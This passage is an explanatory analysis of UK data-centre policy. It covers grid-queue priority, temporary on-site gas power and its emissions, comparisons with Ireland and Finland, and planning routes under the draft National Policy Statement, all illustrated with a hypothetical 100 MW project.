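Business and energy groups mostly supported priority. The CBI called it the right approach, and NESO promised to work with the government on it. Regen (2026), a not-for-profit energy group, also supported it in its reply to the consultation, but wanted DESNZ to publish what is in the queue by sector, size, location and date. It also objected that areas without a mayoral authority could not nominate projects, so councils along the south coast of England would be unable to put forward projects at their ports.

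Energy UK, the trade body for energy companies, sent MPs its *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) during the same consultation period. The response focuses more on where data centres are built. Energy UK accepts that the reforms may speed up connections, but it notes projections that data centres could use 12% of Great Britain's electricity by 2050 and argues that today's decisions on siting and design will matter for decades.

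DESNZ had planned to publish a summary of the responses by early July. The Connections Response, published on 28 October, kept the priority measures and the limits on who can sponsor a project, so Regen did not get its route for councils. The government's strategy for where data centres should go, which would address Energy UK's concern, is still unfinished.

#### Countries that put data centres last

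Denmark and Finland have made the opposite choice. Denmark has an emergency law that puts data centres last. *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Finland has ended first come, first served and moved data centres of 10 MW or more to the back of the queue unless they generate power locally. The invented project is thirteen times the 10 MW threshold, so the Finnish rule would apply to it.

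Finland's rule protects homes and factories without requiring ministers to compare a port with a data centre. Unlike the British priority rules, it also rewards developers who bring new electricity supply. But it ranks projects by type, so a data centre that runs hospital systems could wait behind a less important factory. Under the British system, ministers can distinguish between the two, if they choose well.

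### How much capacity could arrive before 2030

The government has not published an estimate, but DESNZ said in March that reserving and reallocating capacity "will likely initially have modest effects".

Still, changing the order of the queue can put more computing on the network. If a speculator holds a 2029 connection and would never build, the country gains by giving it to a real project. But if the holder would have built, the transfer only changes whose data centre opens. That transfer could still bring the government closer to its target without adding any computing, because replacing an ordinary 100 MW data centre with an AI one would count as 100 MW of new AI capacity.

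The useful amount is therefore the capacity that has a date before 2030, belongs to a project that will not be built, and is close enough to a strategic project for that project to use it. Regen asked DESNZ to publish much the same information as is needed to calculate this. As a rough illustration, suppose 15% of the 73 GW of data centres in the queue, or 11 GW, have dates before 2030. If half of them leave and strategic projects are in the right place to use a third of what they release, those projects would gain 1.8 GW of connections, enough for about 1.4 GW of computing equipment. If they could use two thirds, they would gain 3.7 GW, still less than half of the 7.8 GW that the target needs.

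The real figure could easily be lower because there is little time. A developer that applies in mid-2027 will have to wait for an offer, then order transformers and build. Any capacity freed after 2028 will probably come too late for a data centre that is not already under construction. Flexible connections could add to the figure, particularly for operators willing to open with part of their power.

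At a guess, the measures will bring forward between a few hundred megawatts and 2 GW of grid connections by 2030. That would greatly help the five to fifteen projects that received it. The rest of the 6 GW would have to come from connections already on schedule, new network, or generators on the developers' own sites.

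## Temporary power on site before the grid connection

A strategic project can reach the front of the queue and still find that the local network has no power for it. For a few such projects, HM Treasury offers a last resort, which is to generate their own electricity while they wait. It promises a "tightly controlled framework" for this, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). The conditions so far are that:

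- the project is "exceptionally strategic", which the government has yet to define;
- the measures for speeding up grid connections cannot secure capacity in time;
- the generation lasts only until the project has a grid connection;
- the project meets other conditions, such as on energy security.

The government has still to write the framework, so no developer can apply under it yet.

Developers can already seek ordinary planning permission and an environmental permit for a gas plant, so they may not need the government's help. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner finds it unclear why strategic projects should face tight control when other developers are taking this route anyway. As things stand, a developer that ignores all five tests could end up running on gas for longer than one that meets them.

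### What could power the site

| Option | How it makes power | Main drawback for a 130 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | Burning gas spins a shaft, as in a jet engine | Small turbines waste a lot of fuel, especially below full power |
| Gas engine | Burning gas drives pistons, as in a lorry | The site needs many engines, each with an exhaust |
| Fuel cell | A chemical reaction turns gas into electricity without a flame | High cost, and it still emits carbon dioxide when it runs on natural gas |
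| Battery | It doesn't, as it only stores power from elsewhere | It runs down within hours |

In *Why the UK’s AI ambitions demand a new power paradigm*, Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power, which makes turbines, calls them a practical interim solution that could later run on hydrogen. But the Budget that accompanied the Covenant cut £500 million from capital grants for hydrogen, according to Legal 500's *Energy Regulatory Update (UK)* (2026), so developers cannot count on having any by 2030.

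A battery could not run the invented project alone, because one day at 130 MW would take 3,120 MWh of storage. But it could make gas unnecessary where the network is short of capacity for only a few hours. If the network company needed the site to drop from 130 MW to 90 MW for four hours on winter evenings, a 160 MWh battery would cover the gap. The framework ought to make developers rule out combining a battery with this kind of grid connection before they ask for gas.

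#### Gas supply, permits and carbon costs

A site that runs on gas needs a pipeline connection, which is much quicker to get than a grid connection. *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) cites the gas networks' trade body, which says pipeline connections typically take six months to two years. The average wait for a data centre's grid connection is about nine years, according to Ember figures cited by PoliticsHome.

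At an efficiency of 40% to 50%, the invented project would burn 2.3 to 2.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) of gas a year, about as much as 190,000 to 240,000 homes use for heating. Thirteen 10 MW engines would meet the project's full load, but the developer would want two or three more to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

In England, a plant of this size needs an environmental permit from the Environment Agency. The main local pollutants are nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The developer has to model how the exhaust would add to existing pollution, and may have to fit catalysts or taller chimneys. A plant that would be acceptable on open farmland could be harder to permit beside a busy road. Diesel generators are even harder to permit. At a London data centre that was short of one power feed, local planning and permitting requirements ruled out standard diesel generators, according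 to a supplier's case study, Aggreko's *Providing greater resilience at a critical UK Data Centre* (2025).

The operator would also have to buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide under the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, which caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry.

### What a year on gas would emit

At full load, the invented project would use about 1.14 TWh of electricity a year. The UK government's conversion factor for company reporting is about 0.183 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of natural gas. An engine that is 50% efficient burns 2 MWh of gas to generate 1 MWh of electricity, so it emits 0.366 tonnes per MWh of electricity. An engine that is 40% efficient emits 0.458 tonnes.

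The grid figures below come from the government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, which put emissions at 171 kg per MWh in 2023 and aimed for well under 50 kg by 2030.

| Source of power | Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|
| On-site gas, 50% efficient | 417,000 |
| On-site gas, 40% efficient | 521,000 |
| Grid, at the 2023 average | 195,000 |
| Grid, if it meets the 2030 aim | Under 57,000 |

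On-site gas would therefore emit two to three times as much as the average grid supply in 2023, and at least seven times as much as the grid should in 2030. At an illustrative carbon price of £50 a tonne, the operator would pay £21 million to £26 million a year for allowances. None of these figures includes gas that leaks on its way to the site.

The comparison with the grid average makes on-site gas look a little worse than it should, though. When a large new user joins the grid, gas-fired power stations often supply the extra electricity, because wind and solar farms are already producing all they can. An efficient modern gas-fired station emits about as much per MWh as the more efficient engine in the table. For a site that opened today, a grid connection could save quite little in emissions at first, but the saving should grow as gas meets the extra demand in fewer hours.

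### UK sites that plan to use gas

By June 2026, Ofgem had recorded about 117 active cases of data centres seeking a gas connection. These range from first enquiries to formal applications, so the total is no more reliable as a forecast than the electricity queue. Seven have secured a connection, for a combined 15.4 TWh of gas. The invented project would use slightly more gas than the average of those seven.

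*'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) cites BBC reporting that sites near Slough and in Buckinghamshire, Bedfordshire and Cardiff are considering on-site turbines. The largest is Quest Park in Bedfordshire, with 720 MW of computing capacity. Its planning documents show it running entirely on gas until 2034, according to Telegraph reporting relayed by elbalad.news in *بريطانيا تواجه تحديا جديدا في خططها لتطوير البنية التحتية الرقمية*. In Cardiff, the developer Curtis Hall has proposed a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant, just below the size that would need the Welsh government's approval (DCD, *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center*).

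Some developers intend to use on-site power permanently. An energy consultant told the Guardian that investors were in some cases seeking more than 100 MW of permanent gas power, according to Независен Весник's *Центрите за податоци во Велика Британија остануваат без струја*. The law firm SHMA also says that operators who first saw on-site power as a stopgap increasingly treat it as a long-term strategy.

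A government spokesperson told the Ecologist that ministers "firmly expect" data centres to use clean, home-grown power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". This is hard to reconcile with the number of projects already asking for gas. The government could enforce the expectation for strategic projects by withholding approval, but for other projects it would have to rely on planning decisions and permits.

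### What happened in Ireland

Ireland is the nearest example of data centres outgrowing the grid. Data centres used about 15% of the country's electricity in 2021 and 23% in 2025. Most of the growth was around Dublin, where the network ran short of capacity and a temporary moratorium stopped new data centre connections.

Alexander reports that the moratorium pushed some developers towards "islanded" sites, which have no grid connection and run on gas turbines. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament's AI committee, says regulators now worry that the gas network cannot meet the demand either.

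In December 2025 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, Ireland's energy regulator, adopted a policy requiring large new data centres that want to connect to the electricity grid to provide generation or storage to match their demand. It has since proposed a cheaper gas tariff for data centres that agree to have their supply cut off at busy times. Murphy expects they would then switch to diesel generators, which would emit even more carbon. The regulator would not comment because its consultation was still open.

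Murphy also argues that data centres have taken all the renewable capacity added since 2017, leaving Ireland no closer to a clean grid. The first claim is serious, because new wind farms do not reduce fossil fuel use if demand rises just as fast. The second goes too far, because Ireland stopped burning coal for electricity in 2025, which cut emissions even though gas remained. Murphy's party wants to ban new data centres, so he is not neutral.

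#### What carries over to Britain

The shift from grid electricity to gas applies most directly to Britain. A developer that cannot get a grid connection will look for another source of power unless prevented, and British developers are already applying for gas. The new priority rules could make this worse, because data centres that ministers do not choose may wait longer for the grid and the Covenant does not limit their use of gas.

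Interruptible gas would also cause the same problem in Britain. On a cold, still evening, homes need gas for heating and power stations need it to make up for the lack of wind power. A data centre that had to stop burning gas then would probably start its diesel generators, in weather when air pollution tends to linger.

Data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity now. Even with the fourfold rise in consumption that Clark reports for 2030, their share would stay well below Ireland's 23%. Britain also has more choice of where to build them. A data centre in Scotland can use wind power that the grid would otherwise waste, but not if it runs on its own gas plant.

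### The climate objection

Kat Jones, of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, told the Ecologist that the Covenant would "throw our climate commitments under the bus". The campaign group Foxglove calculates that Quest Park and Wapseys Wood, a site in Buckinghamshire, would together emit over 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, more than ExxonMobil's entire UK operations (Foxglove's *Andy Burnham*).

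That figure looks plausible. At the same rate per megawatt as the invented project, 720 MW of gas power at Quest Park would emit 2.3 to 2.9 million tonnes a year. James O'Malley complains in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical* (2026) that some claims about data centres are "not exactly wrong" but lack context. For context, the UK emitted about 370 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024. The invented project would add about 0.1% to that, while the two sites in Foxglove's estimate would add over 1%, which is a lot for two developments.

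The clean power target is under more pressure than the national total. The government wants gas without carbon capture to supply less than 5% of Great Britain's electricity in a typical year from 2030, and one of NESO's two pathways allows 18.1 TWh of it. Sixteen projects like the invented one would generate that much. The seven secured gas connections could generate 6 to 8 TWh, over a third of that amount, if they all ran constantly at full power, though some may be only for backup.

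Not all of this gas generation would necessarily count in the clean power figures. The energy department's method includes a gas engine on a data centre's site if it only generates electricity, but excludes most combined heat and power plants, which also supply useful heat. An operator that sold its engines' heat to a nearby estate could therefore do well on test three and drop out of the clean power figures while emitting the same amount of carbon dioxide. The exclusion made sense for factories in 2024, but Anthony at GridteamAI notes that the annex explaining it does not mention data centres.

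#### The replies

In March, a member of the House of Lords asked about reports that data centre demand would put carbon budgets at risk. Lord Whitehead, an energy minister, pointed to reforms to the connections process (Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2026)). Those reforms could reduce the need for gas at projects that move forward, but not at those that fall behind. The government has raised its estimate of AI's effect on UK emissions over the next decade from under 0.05% to as much as 3.4%.

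The industry says it pays for clean power. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that contracts with data centres underpin about 60% of Moray West, an 800 MW wind farm off Scotland. Such contracts can help get wind farms built, though some studies question how much they contribute. The industry's argument is weak for a site with no grid connection, because the wind power cannot reach it.

Carbon capture is a weak answer too, at least for temporary plants. AVK, which sells power systems to data centres, is pressing the government to accept gas with carbon capture, according to *UK Data Centre Power Supplier Accused of Giving ‘Lifeline’ to Fossil Fuel* (Takver, 2026). Capture equipment is expensive, and few developers would install it on a plant they had to remove after three years. Any developer that did would have a good reason to ask to keep the plant longer.

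A better argument, which the government does not seem to have used, is that the Emissions Trading Scheme caps emissions. If a data centre buys more allowances, other companies have fewer and must cut their emissions or pay more, so in theory the total stays the same. But this moves the burden to steelworks and other power stations, and ministers might loosen the cap if prices rose too far. The cap is therefore a reason to worry less about a few short-lived plants, but not about a hundred permanent ones.

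### How to keep "temporary" temporary

The main danger is that a developer finds its gas plant cheaper than the grid. With invented prices, gas at £30 per MWh burned at 45% efficiency gives a fuel cost of £67 per MWh of electricity. Carbon allowances at £50 a tonne add £20 and maintenance adds £10, for a total of £97. If grid electricity costs £130 per MWh including network charges, switching to it would add about £38 million a year to the invented project's costs.

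The proposed Commitment Fee would not be enough to prevent this. A developer that gave up its grid connection to stay on gas would lose between £30.9 million and £92.6 million, but at those prices it would recover the money in between ten months and two and a half years. It could also accept the connection, get its deposit back and carry on burning gas. The rules therefore have to limit the gas plant itself. They could include:

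- **A firm connection date.** The developer should have a signed grid offer before it gets approval. With only an indicative date, "until the grid connection arrives" could mean 2029 or 2039.
- **An end date that does not move by itself.** If the network company is late, the developer should have to apply for an extension, and ministers should publish their reasons for granting one.
- **A cap on total emissions.** At 45% efficiency, the invented project would emit about 930,000 tonnes in two years. A cap of 950,000 tonnes would leave very little for a third year, so the developer would have to find cleaner power or reduce its load if the connection were late.
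- **A limit on running hours after connection.** The operator may reasonably want to keep some engines as backup, in which case their presence proves nothing. The permit should allow them to run only for tests and emergencies.
- **Money for removal.** A bond would pay to clear the site if the company failed.

These limits need to be in the environmental permit or the planning permission, where a regulator or council can enforce them. A promise to the Ministerial Control Centre might lapse when the ministers leave office.

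Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that a developer with its own power could hoard grid capacity it is in no hurry to use, or disrupt network planning. If the invented project ran on gas while holding a 130 MW place in the queue, another data centre might be waiting for that place, and perhaps burning gas too.

Residents can spot a permanent plant fairly early. A developer that expects to stop using gas in three years would probably rent its engines, so one that buys them outright and signs a fifteen-year gas contract probably plans to run them for longer. It is also a bad sign if the developer asks for a later grid date or sizes the plant for a future expansion. A heat network that depends on the engines' exhaust is another bad sign, because residents of a new estate would object if the council switched off their heating in 2031.

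## Getting planning consent

The Covenant does not grant planning permission. A developer could meet all five tests and win an earlier grid connection, but the planning application is decided separately and could still be refused. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) lists planning support among the things strategic projects will get, but that can only mean advice or a smoother process.

In England, a data centre developer can apply to the local council or, since January 2026, ask a minister to let the project into the national infrastructure route. Before then, even the largest data centres had to go to the council, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

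### The two routes in England

A council weighs the proposal against its own local plan and the National Planning Policy Framework, the government's planning policy for England. Clark explains that the framework already requires councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. According to Mondaq's *NPPF 2026*, the August 2026 version is likely to give them materially more support than the last one. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal to the housing secretary.

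The national route starts when the developer asks the housing secretary for a "section 35 direction", a decision that the project is nationally significant. The developer then prepares a detailed application. The Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, examines it, takes evidence from the council and residents, and makes a recommendation to the minister who decides. If the minister approves the project, they grant a Development Consent Order.

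| | Local council | National infrastructure route |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The council, or the housing secretary on appeal | A secretary of state |
| How a project gets in | The developer applies | A minister must first agree that it is nationally significant |
| Time | About 18 months | About nine months for examination and decision, after the time needed for a direction and an application |
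| What approval covers | Planning permission only | Planning permission, compulsory purchase, road changes and some other consents |
| Environmental impact assessment | Only for some projects | Typically required |
| After a refusal | Appeal to the housing secretary | Challenge in court, or a new application |

The national route suits complicated projects. If a data centre needed a cable across twelve farms, one order could approve the building, the cable and the compulsory purchase of any land whose owner refused to sell. The national route also takes the decision away from local politicians, which matters most to developers whose council opposes the project.

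This route also has drawbacks. Dalcour Maclaren's *Data centre planning* warns that developers have to do much more work before they apply, that the examination is more rigorous, and that the minister may refuse the direction after they have spent money requesting it. A developer planning a simple building on an industrial estate, with a friendly council, has little reason to use this route.

Few developers have chosen the national route so far. In July, Nancy Stuart of the planning consultancy Lichfields counted three projects in *Data Centres: ‘in or out’ as Nationally Significant Infrastructure?* (2026): Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, Ampthill Road in Bedford and New Barn Lane in Dartford. Two of them include power plants big enough to need national consent anyway. The newest direction is for a campus near King's Lynn in Norfolk. This first step took less than seven weeks, from the developer's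 request of 16 October to the housing secretary's decision on 2 December, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026).

#### Which is quicker

Securing planning consent for a data centre takes about 18 months, according to Osborne Clarke's *Data Centres*. *Planning Data Centres In The UK* (Brown, 2026) gives six months for a typical examination under the national route and up to three more for the decision. The two figures are not comparable, because the nine months exclude everything before the examination.

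If the developer of the invented project starts in January 2027, it would have permission from a typical council 18 months later, in July 2028. The national route might take two months to get a direction, nine to prepare the application and nine for the examination and decision, which is 20 months plus a gap before the examination opens. The national route therefore saves no time if the council approves the project. If the council refuses, an appeal could add a year to the council route and make the national one quicker.

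Either way, after two years of construction, the project would open in the second half of 2030. **A strategic project that won a 2029 grid connection could use it on time only if its developer had started the planning process by about mid-2026, before the Covenant existed.** The promise of power before 2030 is therefore worth most to projects that already have planning permission or are close to getting it.

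#### Challenges in court

Opponents can ask the High Court to quash a consent from either route. WilmerHale says recent cases in Buckinghamshire showed the risk of relying on a developer's voluntary environmental commitments instead of a full environmental impact assessment and enforceable conditions. A developer that offered the Covenant's promises on water and efficiency in place of that assessment would be taking the same risk. The firm also advises lenders and tenants to plan for a court quashing the permission after they have signed.

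### What the draft NPS would change

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) applies both to projects that request a direction and to those that go on to apply for consent. Once the government adopts it, the Planning Act 2008 will require the minister to follow it in most cases, though the minister can still refuse a project if its harm would outweigh its benefits.

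#### The 100 MW threshold

Until now ministers have had no minimum size to apply. They have used a 2013 policy statement that covers all kinds of business projects and refers to factors such as substantial size and economic growth. The draft suggests a threshold of 100 MW of rated IT load. Head Topics' *Reino Unido impulsa centros de datos estratégicos para IA con condiciones estrictas* describes the figure as indicative, so a larger project would not qualify automatically and a smaller one might still make a case.

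The invented project has exactly 100 MW of computing equipment, so it meets the threshold if the final wording is "at least 100 MW" but not if it is "more than 100 MW". Its 130 MW grid connection does not count towards the threshold. The two figures can also differ widely in real projects. In a July 2026 direction, the UK Government recorded a campus with up to 300 MW of total power and 240 MW of IT load.

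Many projects would meet the threshold. The average data centre scheme in the connections queue is for 230 MW, which would support about 177 MW of computing equipment at the invented project's ratio. One large building can be enough, since each of the three proposed at Wapseys Wood would have about 100 MW, according to the UK Government's *Section 35 Direction Wapseys Wood*.

Because the route is optional, developers don't need to shrink projects to avoid it, but they may be tempted to enlarge them to qualify. A developer planning 90 MW in a district with a hostile council would have a reason to add 10 MW, even though neighbours often object most to the size of the buildings.

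#### The presumption in favour of consent

The draft's most important feature is what it calls a "presumption of consent". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that, "in all but exceptional circumstances", a minister would be unlikely to refuse consent because of residual impacts, which are the harms left after the developer has done what it can to reduce them.

Suppose people in forty homes would hear a proposed data centre's cooling fans. The developer fits quieter fans and a barrier, which cut the number to ten. The remaining noise at those ten homes is a residual impact. A council could refuse the project because of this noise combined with lost farmland and a spoiled view, but under the draft, a minister would probably approve it.

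According to Head Topics, the exceptions are unacceptable risks to health, defence or irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland. Ordinary noise, traffic and changes to the landscape would rarely qualify. The presumption also has conditions, and the developer would probably have to show that it had first tried to avoid or reduce the harm.

This wording closely follows the government's policy for low-carbon energy projects. A data centre would therefore have much the same advantage in seeking planning consent as a wind farm or a nuclear power station, even though it uses electricity instead of producing it.

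#### The statement of need

The draft also states why the country needs large data centres, so each developer would not have to prove the need again. The need would also be much harder to dispute, because inspectors can disregard arguments against the policy in a final NPS. A resident could still argue that the invented project is in the wrong place, but arguing that Britain has enough data centres would not help.

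Anyone who doubts the national need should therefore say so while the NPS is still a draft. One reason for doubt is that the Treasury's figure of 6 GW for AI by 2030 seems to have started as an estimate for all computing.

### Which tests became planning criteria

Parts of tests one and three have become criteria in the draft National Policy Statement. The other tests mostly appear only in the Covenant, although the draft seems to cover some of the same subjects in general terms. For example, a committee of MPs is examining whether the draft gives appropriate weight to local benefits and has a realistic way to assess jobs.

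| Test | What the draft NPS would assess | What appears to stay only in the Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| One: energy costs | Credible commitments on grid capacity, and the effect on electricity prices | The hope that other customers' bills will fall |
| Two: local investment | Effects on the community, and local benefits in general | The Local Benefit Plan |
| Three: environment | A PUE of 1.3, and use of waste heat | Annual public reports |
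| Four: jobs and suppliers | Jobs and skills, as benefits to weigh | British suppliers and AI hardware |
| Five: security | Resilience and security risks | Reserved computing for public services, and government exercises |

The government had little choice but to leave out the Local Benefit Plan, because such payments cannot count towards planning permission. British chips would raise a similar problem, because a processor's origin seems to have nothing to do with land use.

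The criteria that did carry over into the planning process could become legally binding. A minister can write them into the Development Consent Order as requirements, and breaching such an order is a criminal offence. If an order required the hypothetical project to achieve a PUE of 1.3 in its third year, the operator would have to meet that figure even if it no longer wanted government help.

But the minister does not have to refuse a project that falls short on this assessment. If the invented project were designed for 1.35, the minister could decide that the national need outweighed the shortfall. A developer could therefore get planning consent despite failing test three, or be refused consent despite passing all five tests, for instance because the site would destroy ancient woodland. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner says the tests come on top of existing consent requirements, so a strategic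 project has to satisfy both.

Developers who apply through the council route already have a reason to reuse heat. Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 64* points out that the August framework counts heat recovered from data centres as renewable and low-carbon energy, and gives the benefits of such energy substantial weight. A developer with a signed agreement to heat a nearby estate could ask the council to give the benefits of that heat substantial weight.

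### Why the draft already counts

Ministers can consider the draft national policy statement (NPS) before it is final. Ashfords' *Data centres take a further step* explains that until the government adopts an NPS, section 105 of the Planning Act lets the minister consider any matter that is important and relevant, and that official guidance suggests this could include a draft NPS. A minister told MPs the same about this draft before it was published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

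The draft NPS can also affect council decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the NPS can be a "material consideration", meaning the council may take it into account. The council decides how much weight to give it, and a draft that could still change normally deserves less than a final policy.

If the invented project went to a council in February 2027, its developer could cite the draft's statement of need. Opponents could also cite the draft to ask for evidence on electricity prices or a plan to use the waste heat. A council that ignored the draft could give the losing side an argument on appeal or in court.

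### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The draft NPS covers only England, because the other three nations run their own planning systems. The department says it may be a material consideration in Scotland and Wales, but does not mention Northern Ireland.

#### The Scottish vote

Scottish planning policy already favours "green data centres" by giving them the status of national developments, but Computer Weekly's *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma* notes that it doesn't define the term. A developer can therefore claim the status for almost any site that buys renewable power, and an opponent can dispute the claim.

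On 16 September 2026, the Scottish Greens asked the Scottish Parliament to halt planning applications for new hyperscale data centres until there was a national strategy. The Parliament refused. It voted 72 to 32, with 16 abstentions, for a government amendment promising national guidance by the end of the year, according to LBC's *MSPs reject moratorium on data centres as minister vows new guidance*. It also passed a Labour amendment stressing that nobody should take planning decisions on data centres before the guidance exists.

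The minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, said decisions were "highly unlikely" before the guidance was final, but ITPro's *Scotland promises greater scrutiny of hyperscale data center applications* reported that there would be none. TechRadar called the result a de facto moratorium.

The Scottish Parliament's vote for a pause on data centres is not legally binding, because a motion only records the Parliament's opinion. Councils still decide applications, and if a council misses the legal time limit, the developer can appeal. Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026) criticises the Scottish Government for refusing to use its own planning powers to make the pause certain.

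In a separate, binding change, Scotland now requires a full environmental impact assessment for data centres of 50 MW or more, including those with applications already in the system. Councils must also notify ministers of applications above 50 MW, according to LBC's *Greens urge MSPs to vote for moratorium on hyperscale data centres*. The invented project would be well over 50 MW whether officials counted its computing equipment or its grid connection.

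#### Wales and Northern Ireland

In Wales, the council normally decides planning applications, and Welsh ministers can take over important ones. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* lists planned developments of 148 MW and 150 MW in Cardiff, 200 MW in Newport, about 600 MW in Bridgend and 349 MW on Anglesey, a total of roughly 1.4 GW. If they were in England, all five might be large enough for England's national route, depending on how much of each figure is for computing equipment. Wales also has two AI Growth Zones. The UK government can designate zones in Wales and offer help with power, but it cannot use that route to approve the buildings.

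In Northern Ireland, councils decide most planning applications, and the Department for Infrastructure decides the most significant ones. Developers there have less reason to meet the Covenant's tests, because the main reward for meeting them is a better place in a queue that covers only Great Britain.

### The case against the presumption

Campaigners' most common objection is about local democracy. When Wapseys Wood entered the national route in March, Tom Hegarty of Foxglove asked whether ministers would push through a gas-powered site without local people "having any say in the matter at all" (Computer Weekly, *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status*). Baroness Pinnock and other members of the House of Lords had raised the same concern in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations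 Debate*, 2025).

Hegarty overstates what residents lose, because anyone can make a submission to the examination and the council can report on the local effects. Ministers could already decide disputed projects on appeal. Even so, residents lose the chance to persuade councillors whom they can vote out. They may also hear about projects later. Stuart notes that rules in force since 24 July removed the developer's legal duty to consult before applying, though official guidance still encourages it. The presumption makes this worse, because residents would be taking part in a process that already favours approval.

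In my view the objection about climate is stronger.

The government gives low-carbon energy projects a presumption because they cut emissions, but data centres add to demand, and some would burn gas for years. In *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), Foxglove and other groups asked ministers to ensure that the NPS properly addressed energy use and environmental harm. The draft's criteria on efficiency, heat and grid capacity partly do this, but none limits a site's total emissions, and a site with a PUE of 1.3 could still run on gas.

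The government replies that the benefits of computing are national while the harm is local, so a council that sees only the harm will refuse too often. This argument has some merit, because if every council turned down its own 100 MW site for sensible local reasons, the country would have none. It justifies letting a minister decide, but it does not show that the minister should start with a presumption in favour of consent. The government could drop that presumption and keep the national route.

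Another problem is that a presumption applies to one project at a time. Sixty projects like the invented one would provide the 6 GW, but unless the final NPS sets a limit, the sixty-first would be treated as favourably as the first. Patrick Harvie, the Green MSP who led the Scottish debate, similarly said that Scotland's planned guidance could not settle how much data infrastructure the country needs. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the UK government, told Computer Weekly that Scotland needs strategic planning instead of "either a blanket moratorium or a free-for-all". England's equivalent would be the unfinished national plan for where data centres should go.

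The developer's freedom to choose its route also looks one-sided. techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure* shows that techUK lobbied for it. A developer can use a friendly council or avoid a hostile one, while residents and councils have no right to send a project to the minister or keep a project from going to the minister. But forcing every large site onto the national route would take even more decisions away from councils.

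### How to influence the final version

The government's consultation is open to anyone until 11:59pm on 8 January 2027. Responses are most useful if they answer its questions. The department particularly wants to hear from planning authorities and communities near existing or proposed sites.

The House of Commons has also set up a cross-party committee to examine the draft, with MPs from seven select committees and Toby Perkins as chair. The committee called on 4 December for written evidence by 21 December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). That leaves 17 days, so a parish council that meets monthly may have to agree its response by email.

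The committee wants to know, among other things, whether 100 MW is the right threshold, whether the Green Belt protections are appropriate, and whether the draft deals properly with water stress and the combined effect of several data centres in one area. It will hold evidence sessions and then send the government its recommended changes.

Specific suggestions are likely to be more useful than general support or opposition. A council could propose that the National Policy Statement require power usage effectiveness to be measured in operation as well as in the design, or that it state when the national need has been met. A developer near the 100 MW threshold could ask whether exactly 100 MW qualifies.
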